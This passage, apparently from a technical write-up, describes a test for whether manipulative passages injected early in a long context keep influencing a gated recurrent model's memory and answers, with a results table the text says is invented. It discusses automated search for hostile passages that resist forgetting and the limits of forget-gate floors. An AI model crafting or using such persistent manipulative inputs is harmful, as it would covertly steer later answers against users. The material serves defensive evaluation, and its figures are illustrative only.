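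An automated search should look for passages that lower α during the text that follows, and for later texts that keep α low on their own. The later text should also vary, and could include ordinary prose, a return to the passage's subject, and repetitive filler such as the line breaks that disturbed Mamba-2. If the developer wants to make a claim about hostile input, the worst combination of passage and later text matters more than the average.

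With 300 passages, five later texts and 100,000 tokens per run, the test would process about 150 million tokens. All passages can share the same five neutral runs, so those runs add little to the total. The automated search would add more.

The results below are invented to show how to read the test. Each weight gap is relative to an ordinary passage's gap at the first measurement. The later measurements come 5,000 and 10,000 tokens after the first.

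| Early passage | Weight gap: first, 5,000, 10,000 | Different answers: first, 5,000, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 0.10, 0.010 | 5%, 1%, 0% |
| Unusual but harmless | 3.0, 0.30, 0.030 | 8%, 2%, 0% |
| Manipulative, written by hand | 1.5, 0.15, 0.015 | 20%, 18%, 17% |
| Manipulative, found by search | 2.0, 1.80, 1.62 | 20%, 19%, 18% |
| Safety instruction to keep | 1.2, 0.12, 0.012 | 60%, 12%, 1% |

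The unusual passage causes a gap three times as large as the ordinary one, but both gaps shrink tenfold every 5,000 tokens. Surprise made the write larger but did not slow its fading. The gap from the unusual passage therefore takes about 2,400 tokens longer to shrink to any given size.

The handwritten manipulative passage fades from the weights just as quickly, but it still changes 17% of the answers at the end. A gate floor wouldn't fix that, so the developer should check whether normalisation is enlarging what remains or whether the passage has left a trace in another part of the model.

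The passage found by search loses only 10% of its weight gap every 5,000 tokens, which suggests low forget gates or rewriting. In a simple linear memory with a forget-gate floor of 0.0001 and no momentum, at most 61% of a gap could remain after 5,000 tokens. If a developer had set such a floor, a gap that was still at 90% would show that the floor wasn't working or that the model didn't meet one of the proof's assumptions.

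The safety instruction's effect is nearly gone after 10,000 tokens. Raising the floor to remove the searched passage would also make the instruction disappear even sooner.

A test can disprove a claim that influence fades, but it can't prove one. If none of 300 randomly chosen passages has a lasting effect, the true rate among similar passages could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. That limit doesn't apply to passages chosen by an attacker, because they aren't a random sample.
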